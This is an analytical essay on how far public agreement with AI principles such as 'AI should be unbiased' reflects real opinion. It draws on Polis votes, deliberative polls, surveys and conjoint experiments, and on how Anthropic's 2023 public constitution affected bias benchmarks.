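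The method works less well when opinion is divided. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, using Bovitz–Forthright, the better panel in Cruz and colleagues' experiment. Forty-five per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and 35 per cent agreed that it will make life worse.

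About 30 per cent chose "neither agree nor disagree" on each statement. Among the rest, agreement was 64 and 50 per cent. The difference between these figures means that at least 14 per cent of those who took a side had a view, and their sum, which exceeds 100 by 14 points, means that at least 14 per cent did not. People with a view could therefore be anything from 14 to 86 per cent of those who took a side. The range is this wide partly because the statements aren't exact opposites, since AI could make some things better and others worse, and because they come from a list of possible effects and not from a split-ballot experiment. But even a perfect experiment would give a low minimum here, because the difference is zero when people with a view split evenly, even if everybody has one.

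The bigger problem is with statements that hardly anyone rejects. The algebra assumes that non-holders agree equally often with both versions, as people who say yes out of habit would. Suppose instead that nobody in either group has ever thought about how a chatbot should behave, but that 95 per cent agree that AI should be unbiased and 95 per cent disagree that it should be biased, because they dislike bias. Then $A$ is 0.95, $B$ is 0.05, and the difference is 0.90. The formula puts the share of holders at 90 per cent or more and acquiescence at zero, although the sample contains no holders.

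In general, if non-holders agree with the original at rate $a_1$ and with the reversed version at rate $a_2$, the difference is

$A-B=h(2q-1)+(1-h)(a_1-a_2)$

and the last term is indistinguishable from held views. A reversed statement can therefore detect people who agree with everything, but it counts a non-holder who is drawn by an agreeable word as a holder. The range of 85 to 95 per cent above is only as good as the assumption that the wording had no pull of its own, which is hardly true of "unbiased".

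### What five points do to a Polis score

A small rise in agreement matters most in the middle of the ranking. If 80 per cent of each opinion group agrees, the GAC is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which was the average score in the 2023 experiment. At 85 per cent in both groups it is 0.72, just under the 0.723 cut-off for the training list. With about 70 votes in each group, three or four more agreeing votes per group could therefore bring an average statement close to the cut-off.

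People without a view could raise overall agreement by five points. If they are a quarter of the voters, a habit of agreeing or an attractive word has to raise their rate of agreement by 20 points, say from 60 to 80 per cent. If they are only a tenth, it has to raise the rate by 50 points, say from 50 to 100 per cent. The larger group seems the likelier source because it requires a less extreme shift in how people answer.

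Statements at the top of the list are safer. If both groups agree at 95 per cent, the score is 0.90, and taking five points off each group still leaves 0.81. Each group would have to lose ten points for the statement to fall to the cut-off. So the statements that look most suspicious, because almost nobody rejected them, depend least on a few points of inflation for their place on the list.

How passes are treated can change the agreement figure by more than five points. In the 2023 vote on "The AI should not try to sway opinion", 72 per cent agreed, 14 per cent disagreed and 14 per cent passed. Leaving out the passes raises agreement to 84 per cent, close to the consensus level. This mistake is easy to make because the table of statements in Polis data lists the number of agrees and disagrees for each statement but no passes, according to *Export*, a guide from The Computational Democracy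 Project, the non-profit organisation behind the software. Passes appear only in the records of individual votes.

Polis also assumes that people support the statements they submit, but *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of Polis conversations, points out that they never get to agree or disagree with those statements. If 56 of 70 votes in the submitter's group are agrees, counting the submitter as another supporter raises agreement from 80.0 to 80.3 per cent, which is too little to matter.

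### Statements that people turned down

Some statements in 2023 scored too low for blind agreement to have been widespread. Huang and colleagues list several that failed because too few people agreed, including "AI should have emotion", "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should not give advice".

These failures set another limit in the model. Non-holders contribute $(1-h)a$ to the agreement with any statement, which can't exceed the total. The lowest score in the experiment corresponds to about 20 per cent agreement in each group, so if non-holders agreed with that statement 90 per cent of the time, they could be at most 22 per cent of the people who voted on it. The limit applies only to that statement, because a voter may have a firm opinion about robot clergy and none about bias, and "ordained minister" doesn't have the appeal of "fair" or "honest".

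Eom and colleagues' survey gives a tighter limit on indiscriminate agreement. Only 9 per cent of respondents agreed that AI will never make things up if it is connected to the internet, and 68 per cent disagreed, so at most about one respondent in eleven on that panel could have been agreeing with every statement. The survey also included the statement that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Sixty-five per cent agreed, 11 per cent disagreed and 24 per cent took neither side. A clear majority supported this worthy-sounding principle, but with a middle option available, agreement was thirty points lower than for the top statement on the Polis list.

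Two of the seed statements from 2023 are nearly a reversed pair. One was that the AI should put "the collective or common good" above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put "personal responsibility and individual liberty" above collective welfare. Neither made the list, and Huang and colleagues cite both as examples of statements that lacked consensus across the opinion groups.

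Missing the cut-off is a weak test on its own, because both statements could have won 80 per cent agreement and still failed. They also aren't exact opposites, since a person can reject both on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't rank such things. Their wording is still useful evidence. Most people approve of both the common good and liberty, so if attractive terms were enough, both statements should have done well. But the wording of each also made clear what the AI would give up, and voters evidently noticed. That suggests that agreeable wording works best when the statement doesn't mention a trade-off, which is true of "AI should be unbiased" and of most of the statements near the top.

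Consultations with more specific rules also find uneven support. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process in which members of the public helped write policies for AI systems on three issues. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63 to 95 per cent, and support for each whole policy from 75 to 81 per cent. One clause, which a person could reasonably oppose, told the AI to prefer medical journals to pharmaceutical companies when the two contradict each other. A uniform habit of agreeing would have raised support for every clause by about the same amount, so the 32-point range must come mostly from the clauses' content or wording.

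Politicians reject some AI policies as well. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and about 500 more in 2023, asking whether various policy responses to AI would be good for the country. Majorities favoured stricter data privacy rules (80 per cent), retraining for workers (76 per cent), regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72 per cent) and checks for bias in AI hiring systems (52 per cent). But 58 per cent opposed a universal basic income, and only 24 per cent favoured it. Those strongly opposed made up 45 per cent of all respondents.

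Most of these officials were not experts on AI, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it, but they did not approve every policy on the list. They rejected basic income, the only one with a long political history of its own, on which they had probably made up their minds before anyone mentioned AI. This fits a mixture of firm views on basic income and looser approval of rules for safe and fair systems. It is limited evidence about the public, though, because elected officials are used to judging proposals and rejecting them.

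Support for regulating AI among the officials rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A fixed habit of agreeing can't explain that 18-point rise. Some of it could still have come from people who had no settled view and were reacting to the news, so the rise is stronger evidence against acquiescence than against nonattitudes.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

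In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended public opinion against the pessimism that Converse's work had encouraged. They argued that although individuals often give unstable or poorly informed answers, the public as a whole has sensible preferences, because individual errors cancel out across many answers. By this argument, a consultation could still give a sound result if many respondents had no view, as long as it asked enough people.

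The argument assumes that the errors do not lean towards one answer. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people have a view on a rule, and 12 of those 40 (30 per cent) agree with it. If the other 60 people flip a coin, they add 30 more, and the consultation finds 42 per cent agreement. That overstates agreement among people with a view, but it still correctly puts agreement in the minority, because the coin-flippers split evenly.

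If the 60 agree nine times in ten instead, they add 54, for a total of 66 per cent. A rule that most people with a view reject now appears to have the support of two-thirds of the public. A poll of 1,000 people would estimate that 66 per cent to within three points, and a poll of 52,000, about the size of the one YouGov conducted for Anthropic, to within less than half a point. The larger poll gives a better estimate of how many people press "Agree", but its result is still 36 points above the level of agreement among people who have a view.

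Random errors leave the majority on the right side but can distort its size. In the coin-flipping case, the consultation found 42 per cent agreement when the true figure among people with a view was 30. That error is tolerable in a poll meant to show which side is ahead, but a Polis consultation ranks statements by level of agreement and applies a cutoff, so the size of the majority matters too.

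A larger sample would reduce the error that comes from chance. A score near the cut-off has a margin of roughly plus or minus 0.10 with about 70 votes in each group, and about 0.03 with 700. A five-point lift from non-holders moves the score by about 0.08 in either case. Chance can easily hide that lift in the small consultation, but in the large one, a statement that passes the cut-off because of the lift will outscore a slightly less popular one without it nearly every time.

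## Does the support hold when people are asked again, hear the other side or must choose?

Asking more people to vote once can't separate those who hold a view from those who merely lean towards "agree", but other designs can test how firm an answer is. Someone with a definite view on an AI rule should usually give the same answer again after thinking about it, and should often keep it after reading a decent argument against it. The view should also still guide them when they have to give up something else they want. Researchers have run all three tests on AI, but most of their questions concern laws or product design, so the results bear only indirectly on a principle such as "AI should be unbiased".

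### Asking again after a weekend of discussion

In a Deliberative Poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a sample of the public, give part of it balanced information and time to discuss the issue, and then survey everyone again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta held in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. They met by video in small groups moderated by software, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, on matters such as whether a chatbot should tell users it is a chatbot.

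Another 1,108 people, the control group, answered both surveys without joining the discussions. Opinions can change between two surveys for reasons that have nothing to do with a forum, such as the news, so the usual estimate of its effect subtracts one group's change from the other's:

$\text{effect}=(P_2-P_1)-(C_2-C_1)$

Here $P$ is the share of participants who hold an opinion, $C$ is the share of the control group who do, and the numbers mark the first and second survey. If support rises by five points among participants and by two in the control group, three of those points are attributed to the forum. Chang and colleagues make this comparison for the proposals. The figures below give only the participants' answers before and after the forum, without subtracting the control group's change.

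| | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used a chatbot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Participants in all four countries came to see AI more favourably, by four to nine points. But 7 to 12 per cent of them had apparently tried a chatbot for the first time since the first survey, so some of the change may have come from using one rather than from hearing arguments about AI.

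Participants also rated statements about AI, and across the four countries agreement rose most for the statement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. It rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, but by only 2.9 in Brazil and 3.9 in Germany. The statement describes how chatbots work rather than how they should work, but many people had evidently not connected bias with training data before, and making that connection may well change how they understand "AI should be unbiased". Agreement that chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically fell in every country, by up to 7.1 points in Brazil, so people had not simply become more likely to agree with whatever they read.

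People may change their answers after deliberation because they had no real opinion at first, or because they had one and heard a good reason to revise it. An American participant may have said in the first survey that AI had a bad effect only because the question needed an answer, in which case almost anything he heard that weekend could have changed his answer. Or he may have had a firm, reasoned doubt that an expert then resolved.

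Researchers could use the control group to help tell these apart if they looked at individuals as well as totals. Suppose that 20 per cent of the control group switch sides between the two surveys, and 30 per cent of the participants do. The control group heard no arguments, so 20 per cent is roughly the rate at which answers to that question change anyway, and the discussion accounts for the other ten points. Totals can't show how many people switched. The American share with a positive view rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, which could have happened with anything from 5 to 96 per cent of the participants changing their answers. In Converse's panel, too, a great deal of switching didn't show in the totals.

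An unchanged opinion is also ambiguous. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions should be treated as considered judgements because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. Such answers do deserve more trust than first reactions. But if people with no view on a statement agreed with it because of its wording, they may do so again in the second survey, which uses the same wording.

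The forum's participants were also unusual. A third of the roughly 16,300 people YouGov interviewed for the first survey were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and 39 per cent turned up, whereas 74 per cent of the control group completed their second survey. The control group therefore includes people who would not have attended, so the two groups differ in more than the discussion. Chang and colleagues consider the weighted results generalisable to each country's population. Weighting can correct for age, gender and education, but it can't make up for the absence of people too uninterested in the subject to spend a weekend on it, and one would expect most of the non-holders to be among them.

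More recent forums have used the method on narrower questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a state law about algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The forum included 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Lab's summary doesn't report how opinions moved, and the small samples make modest shifts hard to detect. On a question that splits people evenly, the final answers of the national forum and control groups would have to differ by about nine points to exceed the margin of error, and those of the Colorado groups by about 18. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer would lower these thresholds somewhat, but a shift as small as those in the table above could still easily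 have gone unnoticed in Colorado.

In November 2025 the Lab ran another forum, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Its 503 participants came from the United States and India, and its partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, which have an interest in the answers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were open to these uses with safeguards, such as the agent asking for approval before it completes an action. This is a substantive view, because it rules out agents that move money without asking, and some users would want such agents.

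A Deliberative Poll on government uses of AI, by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, also compared participants with a control group (abstract on the *Science and Technology* page of Stanford's CDDRL, the Lab's parent centre). Participants considered how AI might help officials to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work scheme and decide on parole. As in Meta's forum, they became more supportive overall once they knew more, so at least some of people's initial wariness could change. Agreement with a restrictive rule might therefore fall after a discussion, though neither forum tested a rule as general as those in the 2023 vote.

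### Reading the arguments on both sides

The Program for Public Consultation, a survey group at the University of Maryland, briefs its respondents and shows them arguments for and against a proposal before asking them to decide. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* contains the questions and results from its online survey of 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025, which covered six proposals on AI. One would require programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test run by the government or a government-approved independent body before general use. Respondents read five arguments on each side, in alternation, and rated how convincing each was.

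| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | Government should act only on clear evidence of a problem | 60% |
| Companies racing for profit cut corners on safety | 84% | Industry can deal with risks faster than government | 64% |
| Faulty programs have cost people wages and homes | 84% | The law already holds companies liable | 62% |
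| Insurers have used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them | 59% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse | 77% | Officials would put their own bias into the tests | 69% |

After all ten arguments, 79 per cent favoured the proposal and 20 per cent opposed it. Since 83 per cent found the first argument for testing convincing and 60 per cent found the first argument against it convincing, at least 43 per cent must have found both convincing. The most successful argument against testing convinced 69 per cent, so at least 48 per cent of the sample must have accepted it and still favoured the proposal, which is some evidence that they had a view.

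This evidence counts for less if "convincing" was just an easy answer. Rating a single argument from "very unconvincing" to "very convincing" is much like agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, and a respondent inclined to say yes will find every argument convincing. Party supporters generally found the arguments on both sides more convincing than independents did, which looks partly like a habit of giving favourable answers. But independents had heard the least about AI. If support came mainly from people who knew nothing about the subject and approved of whatever sounded responsible, independents should have been the most likely to favour testing. Only 63 per cent of them did, compared with 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats.

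The arguments about bias were the most evenly matched. The argument in favour led by eight points, compared with 20 or more in each of the other four pairs. Both arguments treated bias as bad, but one was about bias in the programs and the other was about bias among the federal officials who would write the tests. At least 46 per cent of respondents found both convincing, which is reasonable, since a person may distrust both a bank's software and the government's inspectors. These respondents could all agree that AI should be unbiased but disagree about who should be trusted to check it.

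The final majority also included some lukewarm supporters. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70 per cent rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9 per cent of the sample favoured it while rating it just tolerable or worse. Almost nobody declined to answer, so any respondents who still had no view after the reading are counted among the 79 per cent in favour or the 20 per cent against.

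Three features of the survey make it a weaker test than it looks. First, every respondent read the arguments, so there is no comparison group to show how many people they swayed. Second, the case for testing was more vivid. It described people who had lost their wages and homes because of a faulty program, whereas the case against it covered innovation and costs in general terms. An opposing argument about a cancer detector delayed while awaiting approval, for example, might have persuaded more people, although experts from both sides had reviewed the material. Third, some respondents came from Cint, the platform where Cruz and colleagues had found so many careless answers, and this survey took about 20 minutes.

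The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives final support for all six proposals and compares it with results from a March 2024 survey. The Program's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another national survey, of 2,509 adults in February 2026, which repeated five of the six topics.

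| In favour of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use for programs that make important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such programs | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Disclosure of how companies trained them, on request | 72% | 74% | – |
| A ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| A treaty against autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |

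Support stayed between 72 and 86 per cent for two years, during which many Americans used a chatbot for the first time and politicians began to argue about regulation. Support for the treaty changed most. In 2025, between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, including that it could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. The 2025 question also included an international agency to enforce the ban, which the 2026 question, as published, did not mention, so part of the recovery may come from the change in wording. Each year's survey asked different people, so the table shows that overall support was steady, but individuals may have changed their minds a good deal more.

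People did respond to the other side in an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which some respondents read an optimistic or pessimistic political statement about AI and automation. Each statement had more influence on people who had started out with the opposite outlook, so opinions moved closer together.

### Rating every principle or choosing between them

A respondent in Maryland's survey could favour all six proposals, even after ten arguments. CSAIP, an American policy group, also shows respondents arguments for and against each proposal, but it publishes the results as a ranking. It explains in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) that it tested 79 economic policies because "all popularity is relative". Support of 70 per cent is impressive if most policies get 50, but not if most get 75.

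In 1985, the sociologist Duane Alwin and the psychologist Jon Krosnick compared ratings with rankings, using an experiment in the General Social Survey about which qualities parents want in a child. One random group rated the importance of each quality, and another picked the most and least important ones. A parent giving ratings can call honesty, obedience, good manners and curiosity all extremely important, and a respondent in a hurry can give everything the same high mark without reading closely. Ranking requires parents to put some qualities above others. They found that the average order of importance was much the same in both formats, but only the rankings clearly showed the division between parents who prized obedience and those who prized independence of mind.

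This suggests that a consultation with ratings can still get the broad order of priorities about right. What it loses is information about who would give up what. Rankings have a defect of their own, though, because they create some of the opposition they measure. If people rank $k$ items completely at random, the average correlation between any two items is

$\bar r=-\dfrac{1}{k-1}$

since moving one item up the list must push others down. With two items it is −1, and with 13 it is −0.08. Somebody who sincerely cares as much about privacy as about fairness has no way to say so in a ranking, and will look like a person with a preference.

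Conjoint designs are less restrictive than full rankings because people only choose between packages of randomly combined features. Kimon Kieslich, Birte Keller and Christopher Starke applied one to ethical principles for AI in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics by Design* (2022). They asked 1,099 people in Germany about tax fraud detection systems that differed in how well they satisfied seven principles, including fairness, privacy, accuracy and explainability. On the whole, respondents weighted the principles about equally.

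Equal weight on average could mean that respondents didn't distinguish between the principles, or that some cared most about accuracy and others about privacy, and their preferences cancelled out. Kieslich and colleagues sorted respondents by their answers and found groups with different priorities, which supports the second explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because such sorting methods usually find groups even in data with little structure. The study also predates ChatGPT, so most respondents would have had little experience of the systems people now have in mind when they vote on AI principles.

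In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent saw pairs of imaginary regulations for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, with a short, balanced account of benefits and risks before each topic. The regulations differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or technology companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one regulation from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

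Respondents' ratings differed greatly from their choices between the same regulations. Even the less popular features had average ratings above 4, the middle of the scale, so respondents approved on average of regulation by both governments and companies, and of rules for both innovation and safety. When choosing between regulations, they picked those aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by 12 percentage points. They also chose regulation by governments over regulation by companies, and international rules over national ones, but by only about three points each.

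The 12 points understate how often people chose safety when it was at stake, because in many pairs both regulations had the same aim. Let $x$ be the share who choose the safety regulation when the other one aims at innovation. If chance alone set the features, half of the safety regulations faced another safety regulation, and these won half the time on average. The overall share of wins is then

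$\dfrac14+\dfrac{x}{2}\ \text{ for safety, and }\ \dfrac14+\dfrac{1-x}{2}\ \text{ for innovation}$

and the gap between them is $x-\tfrac12$. A gap of 0.12 makes $x$ 0.62, so safety beat innovation in about 62 per cent of the pairs where they competed. The gaps of three points correspond to 53 per cent.

People also give inconsistent answers to such questions. If everyone followed their preference only about 87 per cent of the time, which is consistent with Jenke and King's results, the 62 per cent who chose safety would correspond to roughly 66 per cent without that noise. About a third would still prefer innovation, although almost everybody would presumably agree with a statement such as "AI should be safe". That minority may also support safety but think that existing rules suffice, or that new medical uses of AI would save more lives than extra caution would.

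Chinese, British and American respondents were among the strongest supporters of the statement that AI requires regulation. But when respondents had to choose between safety and innovation, the British had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while the Chinese preference for safety was not statistically significant ($p=0.072$). Many Chinese respondents may well have wanted regulation that helps the AI industry. A developer or government that saw only the answers to the first question would have missed this difference between the British and Chinese publics.

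There are good signs that much of the preference for safety is real. People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally chose safety more often, and random answers would not have matched their other beliefs in this way. Respondents also preferred governments to companies in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace, which is hard to explain by a liking for the word "government". However, Lundgren and Tallberg questioned each person only once. The word "safety" also has some of the appeal of "unbiased", though the alternative, "innovation", is attractive too.

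### Signing a petition

Besides asking for opinions, Battiston and colleagues asked their 11,418 respondents whether they would sign any of three petitions about AI and automation, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. At the end of the survey, those who had said yes could follow a link to the petition on Change.org. Almost 43 per cent of respondents said they intended to sign, but only about 3 per cent did, which is roughly 340 people, or one in 14 of those who had said they would.

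Not signing does not show that the other 13 had no view. Signing meant leaving the survey for another website and putting one's name to a public document, which many people avoid on principle or think useless. Paid respondents also have good reason to finish and move on. Measuring how much of the gap is specific to AI would require making the same offer on an issue where most people have settled views, such as pensions. The 3 per cent is better read as a minimum for the share of people who cared enough to do something small. Battiston and colleagues scale it up to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but that assumes every American would be offered the link at the end of a survey.

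The choice of petition is more informative. In the control group, which read no political statement, 17 per cent were willing to sign the pessimistic petition, 16 per cent the balanced one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. Among the people who signed, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. The optimistic petition accounted for over a quarter of the control group's promises to sign but only an eighth of the signatures, so enthusiasm for AI was apparently the opinion people were least likely to act on. The balanced petition, which asked for both support for technology and protection for workers, also required signers to give up the least.

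The statements could move opinion and willingness to act in opposite directions. Respondents who read the balanced political statement were four points more likely than the control group to want politicians to intervene, but those who read either the balanced or the optimistic statement were about three points less likely to say they would sign a petition. Support for intervention in general also did not correspond neatly to support for particular measures. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and spending on education. If respondents had worked out which measures followed from their general position, the optimistic and pessimistic statements would probably have moved support in different directions. Answers did fit this pattern for a tax on robots, which the pessimistic group supported more than the optimistic group did.

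### Answers that seem to contradict each other

An answer may also be empty if the same person gives another answer that contradicts it. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports three surveys by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, one in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 American adults in all. Seventy-one per cent agreed that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, deserves respectful treatment, and 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 40 per cent must have held both opinions.

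These two opinions are consistent, and holding both is a fairly ordinary moral position rather than a sign of confusion. The first is about how people should treat sentient AI if it exists, and the second is about whether anyone should create it. Some people may want the ban because they think a sentient machine would deserve respect and expect companies to treat it badly, much as a dog lover may want to stop people breeding dogs for fights. Others may want the ban because they fear such machines, and still think it wrong to mistreat one.

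Only 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, 33 points fewer than supported respect. This isn't a contradiction either, since people can owe respect to things that have no legal rights. But many who agreed with the general statement rejected one of the more definite things it might imply, and their agreement alone doesn't show what else they would have rejected.

Political scientists found a much sharper version of this pattern long before anyone polled the public about AI. In a 1960 study, James Prothro and Charles Grigg asked voters in two American university towns, Ann Arbor and Tallahassee, about the principles of democracy and particular applications of them. About 95 to 98 per cent agreed with general statements, such as that public officials should be chosen by majority vote. But about half would have restricted voting in a city referendum to people who were well informed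 about the issue, and about half would have barred a legally elected communist from taking office as mayor. Supporting majority rule conflicts with keeping the winner out of office, unless the voter had always meant majority rule with exceptions.

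## What can a training rule track when people agree that AI should be unbiased?

Voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee could approve of majority rule without deciding what it required. A chatbot's developer can't leave the meaning of "unbiased" open, because every answer the chatbot gives about abortion or hiring follows some interpretation of the word, whether or not anyone chose it. Huang and colleagues published enough detail about the 2023 experiment for others to trace the idea from the public's statements to the trained model.

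### Ten statements become four principles

Ten of the statements that qualified for training were about bias or objectivity. The team merged them into four so that an idea would not get extra weight just because several people had submitted it. The table gives each of the four principles in shortened form, what participants had written, and an invented example of the kind of response it might favour if a user asked whether the government should raise the minimum wage.

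| Choose the response that… | What participants had written | Response it might favour |
|---|---|---|
| is as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic | AI should have no bias and be objective on every subject | Explains the issue and takes no side |
| gives balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation | AI should present every side, including both sides of the political spectrum | Gives employers' and workers' arguments equal space |
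| keeps closest to facts rather than opinion | AI should state only proven facts and not inject its opinion | Reports studies of jobs and pay, and leaves out arguments about justice |
| most encourages the user to look at other sources | AI should warn people not to rely on it alone | Answers briefly and recommends further reading |

A good answer could satisfy all four on many questions, but on others they conflict. If nearly all the evidence is on one side of a dispute, giving both sides equal space misrepresents the facts, while an answer that keeps to the facts looks one-sided. The merging made this conflict more likely. One participant had asked for both sides "of the political spectrum", but the merged principle covers all sides of any "situation", which could include whether the moon landings were real.

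The team left this conflict, like others on the list, to the model. In Constitutional AI, as Anthropic described it in 2022, the grader model applies one randomly drawn principle to each pair of responses, so it may reward the balanced answer about wages in one comparison and the answer that sticks to studies in the next. The trained model ends up with a compromise that no participant voted on and nobody at the company wrote down.

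The four principles make up about 5 per cent of the 75, though a few others, such as the one on being "fair and impartial", overlap with them. Merging statements was defensible, since people had not seen all the earlier ones when they wrote their own, but it also removed most of the extra weight that public interest would have given the subject.

### What the training changed

Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained the same way on Anthropic's. They measured stereotypes with BBQ, a test that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2021. Some of its questions are about short scenes that leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a scene might describe a rich man and a poor man outside a robbed shop, and the question might be which of them robbed it. A model that picks the poor man has relied on a stereotype, because the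 scene doesn't reveal the robber.

The public model had a lower bias score than the other model in all nine categories, which include age, race, religion and disability. The public had asked for an unbiased AI, but its principles about bias may not have caused the lower scores. Anthropic's own constitution mentioned stereotypes and included an instruction for the grader to compare responses for "social bias". The public's list had neither. Huang and colleagues think the comparatively large drop in disability bias may come from the public's emphasis on accessibility, which is a separate principle. Because the team replaced the whole list at once, the experiment can't show which principles lowered the scores.

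The way BBQ counts bias matters too. For scenes with missing information, its creators defined the score as

$s=(1-c)(2b-1)$

where $c$ is the share of questions on which the model correctly answers that it can't tell, and $b$ is the share of its other answers that follow the stereotype. Suppose that 60 per cent of those other answers do. If the model answers "can't tell" 80 per cent of the time, the score is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it does so 90 per cent of the time, the score falls to 0.02, although the remaining answers follow stereotypes as often as before. A model can therefore lower its score just by committing itself less often, which is reasonable behaviour in these scenes.

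The public model also gave fewer definite answers on politics. OpinionQA, another test, compares the spread of a model's answers to opinion survey questions with the answers of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public model's scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model's for every group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to answer more often, usually adding that it did not want to give subjective opinions, and they suspect that the principles on impartiality were responsible. Both models matched liberals better than conservatives, and changing the constitution made no measurable difference to that lean.

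Declining to pick a survey answer is a mild kind of refusal, since a model could still explain the arguments about abortion to anyone who asked. But a voter who agreed that AI should be unbiased because they thought chatbots leaned left got no measurable correction of that lean.

The public model was more willing to answer questions about factual controversies. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length that the landings were real, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles replied that it had no view. Asked whether climate change was real, the public model first disclaimed any judgement and then replied that the scientific consensus was overwhelming. Huang and colleagues see a consistent pattern, in which its answers follow the evidence where there is some and stay neutral on subjective matters. That doesn't quite fit its reply that dogfights to the death should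 "absolutely be banned", which is a moral judgement. The model may have taken sides wherever hardly anyone would object. The team chose these prompts to bring out differences between the models, so they don't show how often such differences occur.

People who agreed that AI should be unbiased could have wanted less stereotyping, silence on politics, straight answers about science, or a model equally close to left and right. The training delivered only some of these. When paid raters compared the models in conversation, they judged only helpfulness and harmlessness, so their ratings don't show which model the public would have called less biased.

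### Why the votes can't settle the meaning

Suppose that some voters want a chatbot to treat everyone identically ($I$) and that others want it to compensate for past discrimination ($C$). By Bayes' rule, an "Agree" vote changes the odds between the two readings as follows:

$\dfrac{P(I\mid\text{agree})}{P(C\mid\text{agree})}=\dfrac{P(\text{agree}\mid I)}{P(\text{agree}\mid C)}\cdot\dfrac{P(I)}{P(C)}$

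If 95 per cent of both kinds of voter agree that AI should be unbiased, the first fraction on the right is 1, and even a million votes for the statement would not change the odds. A vote for a more divisive statement would change them. If 90 per cent of the voters who want compensation agree that AI should "rectify historical injustices", but only 20 per cent of the others do, one vote for it multiplies the odds in favour of the compensating reading by 4.5.

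The 2023 participants did vote on such a statement, but too few of them agreed with it for it to influence the training. The consultation therefore collected evidence about what people meant by bias but did not use it. Any method that keeps only the statements with the most agreement will tend to discard this kind of evidence, because a statement that distinguishes between two interpretations usually divides the voters.

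### What people have in mind

People who bring up bias themselves mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote in their own words for an imagined AI system. Eighteen per cent did not want AI to influence users' opinions, a category in which the researchers included being biased. Twelve per cent asked for something closer to fairness between people, such as not discriminating.

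The participants who named a source of bias disagreed about what it was. One complained of data from the Western world and another of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint", while others objected to a "woke/liberal" one. A developer who removed what one of them disliked might add what another disliked. The 49 per cent who requested truthfulness also differed over what it meant. Some wanted all sides presented, some wanted expert consensus, and some wanted unpopular views. In one of the 50 participant conversations with chatbots that the researchers read, the user took factually correct replies about COVID vaccines for propaganda, yet that user could sincerely have voted for an AI that keeps to the facts.

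Habitual agreement can't explain these answers, because there was no statement to agree with. But they show only what came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention bias may still care about it. They were also hard to interpret. Two researchers who independently coded a sample for the values it expressed reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two careful readers disagree this much about answers several sentences long, a developer can infer very little from one vote.

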